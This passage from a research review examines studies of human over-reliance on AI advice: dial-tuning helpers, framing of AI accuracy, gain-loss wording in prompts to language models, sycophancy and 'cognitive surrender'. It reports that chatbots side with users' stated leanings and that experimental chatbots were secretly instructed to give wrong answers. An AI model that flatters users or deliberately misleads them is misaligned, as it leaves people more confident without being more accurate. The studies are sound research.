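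Order could also have affected scores in the other direction. When people worked alone, those who did the simple task first did better on the rugged one. If practice helps, people might have improved on their third and fourth tasks without the helper, and the measured drop of 0.105 would understate how much the new set-up lowered their scores.

**Some groups had more effort to cut because they searched more when working alone.** In the companion study, which analysed the same participants' solo tasks, people in the loss frame tried more settings than people in the gain frame and spent more of their search on fine-tuning. People who knew the best value tried fewer settings than people who didn't. The same two factors, the frame and whether people knew the best value, also predicted who cut back most once the helper was available.

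The loss-frame group's drop was 13.9 settings larger than the gain-frame group's. That number is the gap between the frames when people worked alone, minus the gap when they worked with the helper. Gurney and colleagues report the changes for each frame but not the levels, and very different levels would produce the same changes:

| Possible pattern | Loss frame, alone → helper | Gain frame, alone → helper |
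|---|---|---|
| Frames differ only when people work alone | 50.3 → 30.4 | 36.5 → 30.4 |
| Frames differ only when people have the helper | 43.2 → 23.2 | 43.2 → 37.1 |

In the first pattern, the loss frame makes people work harder alone, but the extra work disappears when the AI helper joins, so they do the same amount as everyone else. In the second, the loss frame makes people do less than others when the helper is there, which would support the over-reliance reading. The companion study rules out the second pattern in its pure form, because the loss-frame group did search more when alone. The actual effect could fall between the two patterns, and the effort levels for each group would show where.

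People in the loss frame may have started with higher scores than people in the gain frame, so a larger drop doesn't mean that they finished with worse choices.

A loss frame does not always increase search. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, people could draw as many samples as they liked before choosing between risky options, and gain-loss framing had no overall effect on how many they drew. The result for people searching alone may therefore be specific to the task they were given, or to a display that showed them a negative number after every click.

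Constantly seeing negative numbers might also discourage people. *How Outcome Framing and Feedback Influence Decision Patterns over Time* reports that people in a loss condition chose hard options less often over time, and suggests that repeated failures or lost points had made those options seem less worthwhile. If that happened with the dials, the loss-frame group would have put less effort into its later tasks even without a helper. Randomly assigning people to frames would not fix this, because the frame itself would cause the faster decline. Gurney and colleagues report task-by-task changes only for the whole sample. Splitting them by frame would show whether effort was already falling faster in the loss-frame group between its two solo tasks.

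The amount of searching may have gone up with the helper even though the number of clicks went down. When people worked alone, each click tested one setting, so they covered 43 settings. With the helper, each click led it to compare two settings, so 30.4 clicks covered as many as 61.

Clicks also measure the person's effort inaccurately. A person with the helper had only one dial to think about, so each turn may have taken less work than before, and effort could have fallen by more than 30%. Time spent per turn would help settle this, but the researchers did not report it.

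The steady amount of exploration is uncertain for a related reason. If a person moves the left dial one step and the helper moves the right dial eight, the resulting setting is far from the previous one. Gurney and colleagues do not say whether they counted such a setting as exploration. If they did, some of the 13.6 exploring settings resulted from the helper's moves, and people themselves may have done less exploring as well as less fine-tuning.

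**People lost control of a dial.** Over-reliance implies that a person could have done otherwise, but in this task people couldn't reject the helper's choice and set the right dial themselves. They could only take another turn and hope the helper chose better. Scores might have fallen just as much if a clumsy human partner whom nobody trusted had controlled the right dial.

The rule for submitting an answer could make this worse. In the 2019 version, Gurney and Miller counted the last setting tried as the person's choice. The 2023 paper describes a button for finalizing the choice but does not specify whether the same rule applied. If it did, a person working alone could always return to their best setting before stopping, but a person with the helper could restore only the left dial and might be unable to return on turn ten to a good pair found on turn four.

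People who tried fewer settings did not reliably lose more. If people scored worse because they stopped too early, the groups that cut back most should have lost most. That was true for the frames but not for the anchor. With the anchor, people who couldn't see the best value tried 19.1 fewer settings and scored 0.090 lower, while people who could see it tried only 6.4 fewer and scored 0.121 lower. The difference between the two losses is small enough to be chance, but if trying fewer settings lowered the scores, the group that cut back three times as much should have lost at least somewhat more.

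The averages may also depend on a few very persistent people. The number of settings people tried alone had a standard deviation of 41.5, almost as large as the average. Gurney and colleagues excluded one participant who had tried 617 settings in a single task, which was more than the total number of settings and about three times as many as the next most persistent person tried. If one person in a group of 200 tries 150 settings alone and 50 with the helper, that person lowers the group's average change by half a setting. Comparing percentage changes would reduce the influence of such people.

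**Stopping sooner can be sensible.** Each click takes time, and under the resource-rational account people should stop when another click is no longer worth it. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same distinction in its study of a conversational aid. Feedback that gave the gist of the information was associated with signs of less oversampling, or collecting unneeded information. Some of the fine-tuning that disappeared from the dial task may also have been unnecessary. Giving up 2.8% of the score to save 30% of the clicks could be worthwhile for someone on a small bonus.

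Whether it was worthwhile depends on what the bonus rewarded. The paper describes the bonus as a reward for better choices in one place and as "based on effort" in another. A person paid for the height of the final setting should stop once the likely improvement is too small to bother with, while a person paid for effort has a reason to keep clicking.

Over-reliance could still explain the sharp fall in effort when the helper arrived, the lack of fine-tuning and the lower scores in the loss frame, since people may have left too much to a helper they didn't understand. But most of these results would also appear if people in the loss frame had worked unusually hard alone, relaxed once they had the helper, and then lost points because it was awkward to work with.

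### A design that would settle the matter

The most important addition is a group that completes all four tasks alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot users with such a group in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, and in one experiment they also gave that group a matching interface. In the dial task, researchers would randomly assign people within each frame to continue alone or get the helper. The helper's effect would be the change in its group beyond the change in the group working alone. Comparing this effect between frames would then keep ordinary fatigue with losses from being counted as part of the frame's influence.

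This would need a larger sample. Suppose half the drop was due to the trend and the helper's own effect was about six settings. If people's changes vary as much as they did in 2023, a study would need about 480 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Testing whether the effect differs between the frames would take more people.

A third group could lose control of the right dial without believing that an AI had it. These participants would have the same helper, described as an automatic dial that sometimes moves to a worse position. If they cut back as much as people who were told it was an AI, faith in AI could not be the reason. The researchers could also let some participants overrule the helper's dial and measure reliance directly by how often they kept its setting.

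To tell whether people stopped too soon, the researchers need a benchmark for stopping. The dial task suits this because a computer stores every landscape in full. The researchers could start from the point where a participant stopped, simulate one more turn with the helper thousands of times, using a sensible choice for the person's dial each time, and calculate the average improvement. They could do the same for the solo tasks. Suppose a participant working alone usually stops when another click would add about half a point, but with the helper stops when it would add two. That person is giving up improvements they had earlier thought worth a click. The benchmark would have to use only the values the person had seen, because people aren't at fault for missing a peak they couldn't see.

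Even when people clearly stop searching too soon, the cause could be a reasonable but false belief about the helper. Researchers should therefore ask participants, before and after each task, how good a result they expect the helper to get them. They could also vary how good the helper is and tell participants truthfully which kind they have. People who use it well would leave more of the search to a strong helper than to a weak one. If participants in the loss frame cut back their own searching by the same amount with both, and passed up worthwhile improvements with the weak one, that would be good evidence that they trust the helper too much.

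## Framing the AI's reliability and the question put to it

An AI's accuracy can be described truthfully in positive or negative terms, a choice called attribute framing. A bank can tell its loan officers that a system is "80% correct" or "20% wrong", and its wording can change how closely they follow the system. The officers' own wording can also change what a chatbot recommends when they consult it. One officer might type that an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, and another that the same applicant has a 30% chance of not repaying.

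### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 university students to play clinicians looking for a fictitious disease. The students had to classify images of tissue samples as positive or negative depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. After some practice, they classified 60 samples, each with a "positive" or "negative" label from a simulated AI above it.

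The AI was right on 50 samples. It mislabeled the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The researchers kept those samples out of the first ten trials so that students would not form a bad first impression of the AI.

Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. (The true figures were 16.7% and 83.3%, which the researchers rounded.) After the 60 samples, the researchers told everyone that the AI was now disconnected, and the students classified 25 more samples alone. These were the error rates on samples of the kind the AI got wrong:

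| What students had read | Students | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 59 | 29% | 19% |

Students who accepted the wrong labels were over-relying, because everything they needed was on the screen and they were able to read it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), an earlier study with the same task, found that people without an AI misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten samples, so they were right about 93% of the time. If a person is 93% accurate, an AI is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, the AI is right in only about 23% of their disagreements, so the students should have kept their own answers. In the pass-fail experiments, by contrast, the stated accuracy gave people a good reason to follow the AI.

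The direct comparison does not support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing the risk of error protected students more than stressing accuracy did. The only significant difference among the three groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, in the second half of the assisted phase (p = 0.022). The two wordings did not differ significantly (p = 0.997 after correction for multiple comparisons). Over the whole assisted phase, the gap between them was 7 points, and the averages imply a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 18 points, so "20% wrong" could be much better or slightly worse than the other wording.

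The case for giving students some figure is stronger. The two informed groups combined had an error rate of 16%, against 29% for the uninformed group, and the interval for that gap runs from about 2 to 24 percentage points. This evidence is still a little shaky, because students unexpectedly made more errors under one version of the colour rule than under the other. When the researchers allowed for this, the overall difference between the three groups in the assisted phase was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

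It's also unclear why the wording would have an effect. At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The "20% wrong" group said 27%, the "80% correct" group 35% and the uninformed group 22%. So the "80% correct" group thought the AI less accurate than the "20% wrong" group did, yet followed more of its wrong labels. Estimates in the "80% correct" group varied a lot, though, and a few people may have typed in the 80% they had read. The uninformed group came closest to the true rate of about one in six, but made the most errors. Knowing how often an AI is wrong does little good unless people also check its individual labels.

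The averages probably describe few students. The standard deviations, between 28 and 37 percentage points, were larger than the averages, which suggests that most students rejected nearly all the wrong labels and a minority accepted most of them. If so, information about accuracy may work mainly by reducing the number of people who stop looking at the samples.

The information did no visible harm, since the groups did equally well on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. But the task could hardly have revealed any harm, because students who ignored the AI completely would still have got those samples right. A phrase that makes people reject an AI's advice whether or not it is right would do more harm to a loan officer who is less accurate than the bank's system.

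### General warnings, and errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute's second experiment replaced the percentages with a general warning. All 198 online participants read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error. Half of them also read that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated this and added a group that read the warning but classified every sample without an AI. In both experiments the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells, and people made these errors on them:

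| Group | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, warned | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment, not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment, warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment, not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning clearly helped in the second experiment (p = 0.005). In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was present. The message was the same both times, so it makes sense to average the two results, giving more weight to the more precise one. On that average, the warning prevented errors on about 9% of these samples, with an interval from roughly 1% to 16%. Warned people in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors as people who had no AI.

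The last column shows that people can keep making an AI's error after they stop using the AI. In the third experiment, people who had not been warned still misclassified 24% of these samples when working alone, compared with 6% for people who had never seen the AI's labels. Vicente and Matute had already found the same effect in 2023. Similarly, bank officers who had worked with a system that wrongly turned down self-employed applicants might continue to turn them down after the bank replaced it.

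The evidence that a warning prevents this is weaker than Vicente and Matute suggest. They argue that the warning mitigated the lasting error because the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without an AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned group's 15% is halfway between the 6% of the group without an AI and the 24% of the unwarned group. The difference between the warned group and the group without an AI lost significance only after a correction for multiple comparisons. As a single test, it would have given a p-value of about 0.04. The warned and unwarned groups also did not differ significantly from each other. The best guess is that the warning removed half of the lasting error, but the data are also consistent with it removing nearly all or almost none.

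The unassisted phase included some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI tended to classify these the way it had misclassified similar samples, and did so more often than people who had not used it. Neither the percentages in the first experiment nor the warning in the second detectably affected this tendency.

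### Other tests of wording

Vicente and Matute describe two earlier comparisons of the same phrases, which had different results. In a study by Lacson and colleagues (2005), people searched for a signal letter among other letters with the help of an automated aid, and they used the aid differently depending on whether it was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song used the Desert Survival Problem, in which people choose items that would help them survive in a desert. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy trusted it less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than those who were told nothing, but it made no difference whether they read "80% accuracy" or "20% error rate". The tissue experiment showed a similar pattern, in that the figure had a clearer effect than its wording.

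A favourable description may also lose its effect once people see the AI fail. According to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), people forgave an AI's small mistakes more readily if someone had described it as competent, but a major mistake destroyed their trust however the AI had been described. This finding is about trust rather than reliance.

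In a hiring experiment, the framing applied to the candidate rather than to the AI. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, had about 750 online participants decide which job candidates to invite to an interview. Each candidate's page listed grades, work experience and a test score, followed by a prediction from a statistical model that was 83% accurate. Some participants saw the candidate's probability of success, some the probability of failure, and some both in a small table. The frame had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI, either overall (p = 0.307) or among those who had passed the attention checks.

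Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other facts on the page drew attention away from the frame. Classic experiments on attribute framing often gave people almost no other information. If the suggestion is right, loan officers, who have a whole file in front of them, may be less affected by framing than the people in those experiments.

However, the agreement rate is a poor measure of this kind of framing. Describing candidates by their chance of success should make people more willing to invite them, whether or not the AI favours them. Suppose the AI favours five candidates and opposes five, and the positive wording leads a participant to invite one more from each group. The participant now agrees with the AI about one more favoured candidate and one fewer opposed candidate, so the agreement rate doesn't change even though two more people get interviews. Comparing the share of candidates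 invited under each wording would have been a better test. The experiment also did not check whether participants had noticed the frame, and fewer than half passed both attention checks.

### How a question's wording changes the advice

People who consult a chatbot also describe the odds themselves. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether the advice depends on how the odds are worded. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both versions end by asking what to do. Each scenario had four probabilities and three wordings (gain, loss and neutral), for a total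 of 2,880 prompts.

Seven language models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each prompt. Between the gain and loss versions, the answer changed in 32.4% of cases. It went from yes to no, or from no to yes, in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and they mostly ran in one direction:

| Gain wording → loss wording | Cases out of 6,644 |
|---|---|
| Uncertain → no | 1,301 |
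| Yes → uncertain | 681 |
| Other changes involving "uncertain" | 129 |
| Yes ↔ no | 42 |

The loss wording therefore made the models more cautious. The average depends quite heavily on one small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, which changed its answer in 63% of cases. The other six models changed theirs in 22% to 33% of cases, with an average of about 27%.

The text of the replies also differed. Three raters compared 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced which. On a five-point scale, they rated the replies to the loss wording as making the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and steering the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). Those replies did not sound significantly more certain.

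Models also vary from one run to the next, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often an answer changed when they repeated a prompt exactly. They did this with three of the models and 32 of the scenarios, now rewritten in a conversational style, and tried two ways of making the advice more consistent:

| Comparison | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Same wording, repeated | 7.1% |
| Gain against loss wording | 34.2% |
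| Gain against loss, with an instruction to ignore the wording | 22.8% |
| Gain against loss, with the probabilities in a standard form | 6.7% |

The standard form gives both probabilities in one sentence: a 60% probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome, and a 40% probability that it will not. Zhang and colleagues call this probability canonicalization. It reduced the changes to the level of ordinary variation between runs, as expected, because the gain and loss versions become the same sentence once rewritten. The result shows that the wording of the probability caused the earlier changes. It doesn't show that a deployed system could do the harder task of finding the probability in a user's rambling message and restating it correctly.

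The standard form makes the advice consistent, but not necessarily good. Most of the scenarios have no correct answer because they don't state how much the person could gain or lose, or how much risk the person can bear. The standard sentence mentions the good outcome first, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the opposite order.

Whether a model should ignore the wording is also unclear. Someone who writes about the 40% chance of failure may be worried about failing, and a human adviser might sensibly take that worry into account. But a model that does so is responding to the user's mood as well as the odds, and the user may mistake its answer for an independent opinion.

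### When a model has to choose

Models reverse their choices far more often when "uncertain" is not an option. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models problems like the disease problem, each worded once as gains and once as losses. The models had to choose between a safe option and a gamble, and could answer only A or B. The share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower under the loss wording. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest drop, choosing the safe option 84% of the time under the gain wording and 5% under the loss wording.

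The lack of an "uncertain" option plausibly explains part of the larger effect, but it may not be the whole reason, because the two studies also used different problems. If a model's answers vary between "uncertain" and "no", allowing only "yes" or "no" could turn some of that variation into reversals. Running the same prompts with and without the "uncertain" option would settle this with little effort.

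Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models open up to two, three or four of seven cards before choosing. Each card gave a detail such as cost, timing or the worst case. The gap between the wordings was smaller with cards in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the researchers could be confident that it was under 10 points in only two. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew from 60 points with no cards to 66 with up to four. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so some of the reduction may have come from extra reasons to play safe rather than from less sensitivity to wording.

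None of the six models reasoned at length before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a study by Ge and colleagues in which gain-loss framing had little effect on reasoning models' risky choices. That result may not carry over to open questions about what to do. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, each changed its recommendation in about a third of the cases in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

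The same study included 198 students, who faced the original four problems and the same cards. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they had opened all four, the figures were 67% and 61%, which is not a clear difference. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the study can't show that information protects people from framing. Every student saw the two gain problems first and then two loss problems on other topics, and chose how many cards to open. The students received no advice from an AI, so the study didn't test whether a model's sensitivity to wording carries over to the person who asked.

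### Advice that sides with the user

Users often tell a chatbot which way they are leaning, and chatbots tend to side with them, which is known as sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured how this affects people's choices. The 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or working out a tax bill. In each task, they first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, chat with an ordinary AI for about three minutes, or chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The first message to the AI stated the leaning by default, but participants could edit it.

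The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the user's side. With the extra instruction, these figures rose to 59 points and 77%.

To see whether the chats pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, the researchers compared the final choices of people who had leaned towards a higher answer with those of people who had leaned towards a lower one. Without a chat, the groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary AI reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, as both groups moved towards the middle. The more sycophantic AI reduced it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

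So the ordinary AI took the user's side and still drew people away from their first inclination. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic AI would drive the groups further apart. This probably happens because a chatbot that mostly agrees still mentions some things the person had not thought of, and these influence the person more than another argument for what they already believe. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after chatting with the ordinary AI.

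Three minutes of chat could also shrink such a gap by giving people more time to think, but the more sycophantic chat gave them that time too and had almost no effect. Random noise in people's answers would also bring the groups together, especially in the three tasks with only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with people's stated certainty, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations. However, noise would not have made people more accurate.

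Sycophancy still cancelled most of the benefit of the conversation. The more sycophantic AI made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary one did. It also reduced their errors by less, though this difference was not always significant. An officer who is more certain but no more accurate is a bad result for a bank, and the bank could not detect this from a record of final decisions. Participants rated the more sycophantic AI as less useful and less pleasant to talk to.

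### From the wording to the final decision

None of these experiments measured how the wording of a question to an AI affects the decision a person then makes. Zhang and colleagues, and Chandramouli and Gernand, changed the wording but recorded only the models' answers. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded people's decisions but changed the AI's instructions, not the user's wording.

Most of the changes in advice involved "uncertain", so their effect on decisions depends on how people treat that answer. Suppose a loan officer asks about the chance of default instead of the chance of repayment, and the answer changes from "uncertain" to "no". An officer who approves loans only with clear support would decline either way, but one who wants to approve the loan might take "uncertain" as permission. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common.

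A person's wording may also reveal their leaning without their noticing. A loan officer who already doubts an applicant is probably more likely to ask about default. If the AI then answered more cautiously, the officer would be getting their own doubt back as advice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment the leaning was explicit, so people could allow for the AI's agreement. They may find this harder when they revealed their leaning only by choosing between "repay" and "default".

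Evidence on how to describe an AI's reliability has gaps. Vicente and Matute's participants were students and online workers who did a simple task in one sitting and were better at it than the AI. Describing an AI as "20% wrong" may affect professionals differently if they use it for months, see its mistakes for themselves and are less accurate than it is.

The wording of a question might affect a decision directly or through the model's advice, and one experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would give each person a case in gain or loss wording, and independently send the model the gain or loss version of the same case. Comparing people by the version the model received would show the effect through the advice, and comparing them by the version they read would show the direct effect. People should see only the model's recommendation, because a full reply would probably repeat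 the wording of the question. If the loss wording makes the advice more cautious in a little over a quarter of cases, as in the benchmark, and a quarter of people follow each change in advice, decisions would shift by about 7 percentage points. Detecting that shift with 80% power would take around 800 people for each version sent to the model.

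## Effort and checking when a chatbot supplies the answer

A loan officer who asks a chatbot about a file may spend two minutes on it instead of ten. The officer may also stop comparing the chatbot's figures with the payslips. After a few months of this, the officer may find an ordinary file hard or give up on it sooner when the system is down. Each of these three changes can happen without the others, though people often treat them as one. An officer who lets the chatbot add up an applicant's debts and then checks the total against a bank statement is working less but still checking. Another might spend ten minutes reading the chatbot's explanation without ever looking at the payslips.

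In the dial-tuning task, researchers could count the settings people tried. Most chatbot experiments record little more than the final answer, so researchers have to infer effort and checking largely from that answer.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

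Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short justification either way. These were the shares of correct answers in the first and third experiments, counting every puzzle on which the chat was available, whether or not the person opened it:

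| | Alone | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Correct AI answers raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14.3 (15 in the abstract). The three main experiments had 1,294 participants, and the abstract's total of 1,372 also includes a small online repeat of the first experiment.

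People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, but that figure excludes the puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Across all the puzzles where the AI would have been wrong, they opened the chat and followed its answer about 42% of the time.

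The AI caused fewer errors than even that figure suggests, because many people would have given its wrong answer anyway. A wrong AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, although people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If having the chat available made no difference on puzzles where people left it closed, accuracy on the puzzles where they used it fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. So for every 100 times people consulted a wrong AI, they followed it 80 times but got only about 27 more answers wrong than they would have without it.

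In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle each person had to solve without the chat, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. When the chat was available, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 38.9%. Shaw and Nave conclude that the AI can buffer people against time pressure when it is correct. Hurried people with a correct AI did better than unhurried people without one, but the time limit lowered accuracy by about as much with the chat as without it.

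The time limit also didn't make people consult the AI more or follow its wrong answers more often. They opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without it, and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without it. This doesn't fit the idea that people in a hurry stay closer to the AI's answer. The countdown may have left too little time to type a question and read the reply.

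In the third experiment, 450 people solved the puzzles online. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they had asked for, compared with 20.0% among the others. Yet a wrong AI still left them 18.7 points below their accuracy without it, against 11.7 points for the others. The gap between these two losses could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made a wrong AI less harmful relative to working alone. (The article gives 238 people in the paid group and 212 in the other, but its standard errors and pooled averages fit the reverse.)

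Confidence rose with access to the AI, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment. Some of this increase was justified, since people with the chat were about 5 points more accurate overall than people without it, even counting the AI's wrong answers. In the third experiment, however, people were just as confident on the puzzles where the AI was wrong as on those where it was right, so asking them how sure they were would have done little to reveal that the AI had misled them.

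### Surrender or a reasonable policy?

Shaw and Nave explain these results with a theory of three systems. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), and the theory adds AI as System 3. Shaw and Nave also distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it, from "cognitive surrender", in which the person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

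To distinguish surrender from offloading, the researchers looked at the puzzles on which a person had opened the chat and the AI was wrong. They classed following the AI as surrender, and rejecting its answer and answering correctly as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one.

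The answers alone are not enough to support the labels. Someone who types "10 cents" after seeing it in the chat may have copied it without thinking, reached it on their own and taken the AI's agreement as confirmation, or thought about the puzzle and decided that the AI was probably better at it. Only the first clearly fits the definition of surrender. The offloading label is also odd, because a person who rejects the AI's answer and solves the puzzle has done the work themselves. Response times would help separate these cases, but the article's main results do not include any.

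Following the AI could also be a sensible policy. Participants didn't know about the hidden instructions, and many would have known ChatGPT as a tool that usually gets short puzzles right. By the Bayesian benchmark, an adviser's strong record is a good reason to follow it in a disagreement. Even the sabotaged AI was right about half the time, while people working alone in the first experiment were right 45.8% of the time. On average, participants would therefore have done slightly better by copying every answer than by working alone, and even someone who knew how often the AI was wrong could have chosen to copy it. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be optimal when the AI is better.

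The main objection to this defence is that the puzzles are easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is too much. Anyone who does this sum knows the answer is wrong, whatever the AI's record. So people who adopted a wrong answer probably hadn't checked it, or had checked it badly. But more than half the answers people gave without the AI were wrong too, so many of them weren't checking their own answers either. In the first two experiments, they also had no financial reason to check.

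The paid group gives the best evidence that people followed the AI more than they should have. They were right 64.2% of the time when working alone, which was better than the AI, and the feedback gave them reason to doubt it. They still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they asked for. But they had only six puzzles with the AI, which was wrong on about three, so they may have followed many of these answers before they had seen it fail. The 57.7% is an average, so it doesn't show whether they became more careful.

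Several later works have adopted the idea of surrender without testing whether the behaviour could instead be reasonable reliance on a good source. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview of the risks of treating AI as human-like, repeats the distinction between surrender and offloading. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where Shaw and Nave work, tells readers that the danger is deference to AI, a stronger conclusion than Shaw and Nave's article draws. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro come closest to a published criticism. They point out that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to tell cognitive harm from an efficient division of labour, and that Shaw and Nave never measured whether people would decline to answer.

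### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that their AI usually got wrong, to separate the use of AI from its usefulness. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

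In the first experiment, participants could send each question to a live model, Step 3.5 Flash. In the later ones, they could request one of three answers that the model had given earlier, except in the last experiment, which displayed the answer automatically. In the paid groups, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
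|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| 2, unpaid | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The AI therefore replaced correct answers as well as filling in blanks. In the unpaid groups, it lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so people gave up at least 18 correct answers in every 100 questions. Their score was close to the roughly 11% they would have got by always copying the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the stored answers as incorrect, but two of the 18 match their own list of acceptable answers.

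Only the second experiment measured confidence. Among unpaid people, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, more than two and a half times its original level, while accuracy fell to 10%. The abstract's statement that confidence nearly doubled is true only of the paid group, where it rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

Using questions that the AI gets wrong makes it easier to distinguish unjustified confidence from learning. When an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may know more than before. Participants in this study mostly didn't, so their extra answers and confidence were unjustified. The paid and unpaid groups also saw the same stored answers, so differences between them can't come from the quality of the advice.

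Marcoccia and colleagues go further and argue that the drop in "I don't know" cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. That doesn't follow, because the participants could not have known how the researchers had picked the questions. Under the payment rule, someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time expects to gain 6 cents from each answer they copy, so they should stop saying "I don't know". The paid participants in the last experiment lost an average of about 6 cents per question with the AI, compared with less than 1 cent without it, but that loss reflects how bad the advice was and doesn't show that they judged it badly.

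Participants may have trusted the AI because they had used better ones. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. We therefore can't infer from the experiments how often AI makes people overconfident in ordinary use, or that people ignore what they know about an AI's reliability. A better test of whether they ignore it would use an AI that people had already seen fail on similar questions. If they still stopped saying "I don't know", a mistaken belief about the AI's record would be a less likely explanation.

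Payment reduced how often people asked the AI, from 5.44 to 4.93 of the six questions in the second experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the third. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. Payment also made people with the AI more accurate. They may have trusted their memories more or looked the films up online. The researchers didn't record whether anyone consulted another source, so the experiments have no measure of checking.

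### When correcting the AI takes extra work

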